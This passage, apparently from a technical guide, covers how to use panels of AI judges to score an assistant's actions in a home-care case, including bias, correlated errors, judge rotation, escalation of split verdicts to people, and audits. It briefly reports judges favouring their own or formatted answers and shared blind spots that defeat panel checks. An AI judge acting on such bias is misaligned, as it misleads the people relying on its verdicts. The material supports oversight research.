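| Accept only stable verdicts | Close and contested cases | Unanimous mistakes | None, but takes a person's time |

Three principles, three judges and two orders make 18 judging calls, so the whole procedure takes 20 calls. Rao and Callison-Burch report that judging criteria one at a time, as this procedure does with principles, raises the cost far less than it raises the number of calls.

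Restating the actions takes only two calls, but it may help more than you'd expect, because formatting can sway a judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting. Four of the judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of these pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Position bias was tiny by comparison, but the test for it used two identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. Restating the actions won't remove all self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting answers in another style reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2%.

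The judge should see all the principles even when it is judging only one. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that judges identified violated criteria more accurately when each criterion came with the broader headings above it. A judge that sees "protect health" alone might count a client's distress at a broken confidence as a health effect, then count it again under "keep confidences".

Separate scores also show where judges disagree. Suppose the agency has declared that every principle has a weight of at least 0.2 and that health has at most 0.45. Two judges score telling the daughter 1 point better than booking the nurse on health and 1 point worse on each of the other principles. By the interval test, booking the nurse wins under every permitted weighting. The third judge thinks the drug is dangerous to stop and scores the health difference as 3. With that score, the weighted difference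 ranges from −0.2 to +0.8, so the principles don't settle which action is better and the case goes to a person. That person can see that the judges disagree only about the drug, and can look up the prescription.

Reversing the order also helps enough to justify a second call when the judge reasons and scores criteria each time. In Soumik's tests, this two-call combination raised agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not significant. Part of the gain may come from extra ties, because the method returns "tie" when the two orders disagree and some human verdicts were ties.

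A developer who wants to skip the second order when the judge's confidence is high needs to test that shortcut on the particular judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that the decision model Jev changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs when the order changed, and only 3 of those verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so the shortcut would be fairly safe with Jev. But 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversals and 70% of Qwen3.5's had confidence that high.

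### What a panel is worth

Extra judges add less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. To measure this, a developer marks each judge's verdict on each test case as right or wrong and calculates the correlation *r* between the judges' errors. If every judge's errors have variance σ² and every pair of judges has the same correlation, the average error of *n* judges has variance

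σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent judges would have variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective independent votes:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five judges with *r* = 0.6 count as about 1.5 votes (5 / 3.4). Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/*r*.

| Number of judges | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
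| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Five of them were equivalent to about 2.0. Asking the judges for written reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, although that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

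Panels don't always beat their best member, either. On pairs of chat responses, the majority vote of the nine judges was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. But a developer needs labelled cases to find out which judge is best, and a panel gives some protection against choosing badly. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check product data. The panel was worth only about 2.6 votes but still beat every individual judge.

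*SynthAVE* also found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which supports mixing families. The benefit was much smaller among the nine judges, where the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. For the home-care agency, three judges from different families are probably a reasonable limit. The money for a fourth would be better spent on giving the first three the medication record.

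### Rotating judges

A developer who wants a fair average over many cases can use several judges and still have each case judged only once. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the cases and assigns them to the judges in turn, so that each judge gets an equal share. Each judge is somewhat lenient or strict compared with the panel average. These differences add up to zero across the panel, so they cancel when every judge has the same number of cases.

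Picking a judge at random for each case leaves some of that difference in the result. Let *g* be the variance from a model giving different answers to the same question, *j* the variance between judges, *e* the remaining noise and *N* the number of judge calls. Apart from the variation between questions, which is the same for both methods, the variance of the average score is

random judge: (*g* + *j* + *e*) / *N*

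rotating judges: (*g* + *e*) / *N*

Zhu and colleagues tested this with five models that also served as the judges. On 80 chat questions, rotation reduced this variance by 27% to 40% compared with random choice. They then checked how often each method, using five judge calls per question, ranked a different model first than the full panel did.

| Method | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
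| One judge throughout | 51.3% |
| A random judge each time | 32.8% |
| All five judges on each answer | 27.2% |
| Rotating judges | 20.0% |

Using all five judges on each answer did worse than rotating them, because the same budget then covered only one answer per question instead of five. In a second test, on mental health support, the three methods that used several judges always agreed with the full panel on which model ranked first.

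Rotating judges suits labelling and evaluation. If three judges would keep a client's confidence 50%, 60% and 70% of the time across an agency's cases, rotating them gives about 60% overall, while relying on one could give any of the three figures. Rotation can't correct a bias that all three share, and it doesn't help the client in a single case, who gets whichever judge is next.

### Disagreement as a signal

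*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes using the disagreement between judges that a majority vote discards. The judges score a model's output against legal requirements. If their scores on a requirement differ by more than a set amount, the system treats that requirement as a grey area and asks a person. Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement identifies the right cases. The published test covers 49 examples and four small models, which matched the reference answers 51.5% to 69.1% of the time.

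The closest evidence on judging actions comes from *AURA-Eval* (2026), in which five judges assessed how AI agents behaved in risky situations. Individual judges were right in 63.0% to 74.1% of 243 cases. All five agreed on 86 cases and were right in 84 of them (98%). Accepting only unanimous verdicts would leave about two thirds of the cases for people to decide, and with only 86 unanimous cases, the true error rate of such verdicts could be as high as 8%.

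The nine-judge study had similar results on a larger set. When all nine judges agreed, the verdict was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when any of them disagreed. Having people review every case with some disagreement would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, or roughly 90%, but they would have had to review 681 out of 1,000 cases.

Finer measures could shorten the queue. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) ranked panel verdicts by their risk of being wrong. They scored each ranking by the chance that it rates a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one, and guessing would score 0.50. Simpler measures of the panel's uncertainty scored between 0.50 and 0.79 across five benchmarks.

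Their own score did better on each benchmark, with results from 0.63 to 0.79. It combines how uncertain the panel is (*U*), how badly each judge's confidence fits what the other judges' answers would predict (*C*), and how much the verdict moves when the order or instructions change (*S*). Each is a percentile between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 − ((1 − *U*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *S*))^(1/3)

A verdict with percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 gets a risk of 0.71, higher than their average of 0.63, so one bad sign has extra influence. The ranking worked better on questions with definite answers. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the error rate was 23.0% overall and 6.2% among the safer half of the verdicts. On human preferences between chat responses, it was 34.3% overall and 19.5% among the safer half. Moral choices are probably more like the chat comparisons.

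Disagreement on moral questions may also have a cause other than error. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models mostly disagreed about cases that philosophers also dispute, such as torturing someone to find a bomb. A person who receives such a case may have to set a policy rather than correct a mistake.

When AI judges disagree on a case, asking another AI judge is a poor substitute for asking a person. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had a person settle 378 cases on which six judges had disagreed. Individual judges matched the person's verdict on whether a source supported a claim only 43% to 67% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch tried passing uncertain verdicts from decision models to ordinary AI judges. Even with the best possible thresholds, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge's.

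### Mistakes that everyone makes

Sending cases to people only when the judges disagree cannot catch a mistake that all the judges share. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how common such mistakes are by giving three small models true statements and altered, false versions. If each judge independently misses 20% of the false statements, all three will miss the same one 0.8% of the time. The three models all missed the same false statement 3.1 times as often as independence would predict when a number had been changed, and 18.1 times as often when a name had been changed.

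The same judges made no unanimous mistakes of this kind once they had a trusted reference text. Zhou and Lin therefore test a panel on labelled examples first. If the judges make the same errors too often, the system uses a reference to check every statement the panel accepts, however strongly the judges agree. For the home-care pair, the reference would be the prescription. A reference can show whether the drug is safe to stop, but not how much keeping a confidence matters.

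When AI judges all disagree with one person, they aren't always wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three judges with human votes on 2,351 pairs of responses. All three opposed the human vote in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But only one person voted on each pair, and every competent judge would disagree with an unusual vote.

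### Auditing 300 verdicts

An audit gives the agency its own error rate. Suppose care workers check 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find 24 wrong. The observed error rate *p* is 24 / 300, or 8%. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval, the Wilson formula, uses *z* = 1.96 and *n* = 300:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives about 5.4% to 11.6%. If the judge labelled 10,000 pairs, somewhere between 540 and 1,160 labels are probably wrong.

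The sample has to include unanimous verdicts, because people already see the split ones. If 7,000 of the 10,000 verdicts are unanimous and 3% of those are wrong, 210 errors will enter the training data unreviewed. A random sample of 300 unanimous verdicts would include about nine of these errors.

The agency can check a larger share of the split verdicts than of the unanimous ones, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose the 24 errors consist of 6 among 200 unanimous verdicts (3%) and 18 among 100 split ones (18%). If 90% of all the judge's verdicts are unanimous, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 18%, or 4.5%, rather than the 8% found among the checked verdicts.

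An overall rate can also hide errors that mostly go one way. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), reviewers who had not seen the judge's rulings agreed with it on 92.9% of 1,622 checks of AI agents' work. But the judge had passed 29.5% of the work that reviewers failed, and had failed only 3.3% of the work that they passed. The home-care audit should likewise keep separate counts of wrong decisions to tell the family and wrong decisions to keep quiet.

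At least two reviewers should decide each case before they see the AI judge's verdict. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that merging several people's ratings into one label often makes an AI judge appear to match or surpass people. If two care workers apply the same principles and reach different answers, the agency should record a dispute instead of an error.

A single audit won't stay valid for long if the agency changes the model, the principles or the kinds of cases. Regularly checking a small sample of verdicts can show when the error rate changes. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems, senior reviewers rechecked a random 5% of new and changed entries every week without knowing who had written them.

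### Training labels and irreversible actions

How much checking is enough depends on what a mistake costs. If a wrong verdict costs *L*, a review costs *c* and reviewers are always right, the program should accept a verdict when the judge's probability of being right is at least

1 − *c* / *L*

If a wrong training label is 5 times as bad as having to do a review, the threshold is 0.8. If the judge is choosing an action that can't be undone and a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.999.

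*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to use cases that people have labelled to set a confidence threshold for accepting an AI judge's verdict. The method starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step, stopping before the upper confidence limit on the judge's rate of disagreement with people exceeds what the developer allows. In 1,000 trials on summaries, with 500 labelled examples and a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target 90.8% of the time and gave verdicts on 55.7% of the items. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence reached 90% met the target in only 42.0% of trials. The method's guarantee of agreement applies only to cases like those in the labelled set.

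Current judges can't meet the higher threshold. Jev was right on 97.8% of the 2,332 items for which its confidence was 1, although some of the apparent errors came from faulty answer keys. An ordinary audit also can't establish such a low error rate. Finding no errors in 300 verdicts shows only that the rate is probably below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free verdicts.

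| | Labelling training data | Choosing an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A consistent leaning that the next model learns | One serious mistake |
| Judges | One per case, in rotation | Three families on every case |
| Model calls per pair | 8 | 20 |
| Unstable verdict | Leave it out, label it 50/50 or ask a person | A person decides |
| Unanimous verdict | Check a random sample | A person approves it first |

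When the judge labels training data, the direction of its errors matters more than their number. If nearly all the wrong labels mark silence as the better action, the next model learns to keep confidences that it should break. Leaving out every unstable pair also removes the hard cases, so the model learns mostly from easy ones. Sending some of the unstable pairs to people to label would keep those cases in the data.

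Requiring all the judges to agree before an irreversible action reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Theoria* (2026), which checked answers to difficult questions, a majority of three methods accepted 59% of the answers, and 93.6% of those were correct. Requiring all three to agree raised accuracy to 97.0% but reduced the share of answers accepted to 36%. A care agency would be unlikely to accept being wrong in 3% of the cases where it broke a confidence.

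The assistant can cancel a nurse's call or move it earlier, but it can't take back what it has told the daughter. The agency could therefore let the program book the nurse after a stable verdict but require a person's approval before the assistant tells the daughter. That rule is safe only if the medication record shows that the client can wait. Otherwise, the delay could also do permanent harm, and the assistant should phone the on-call nurse while a person decides.
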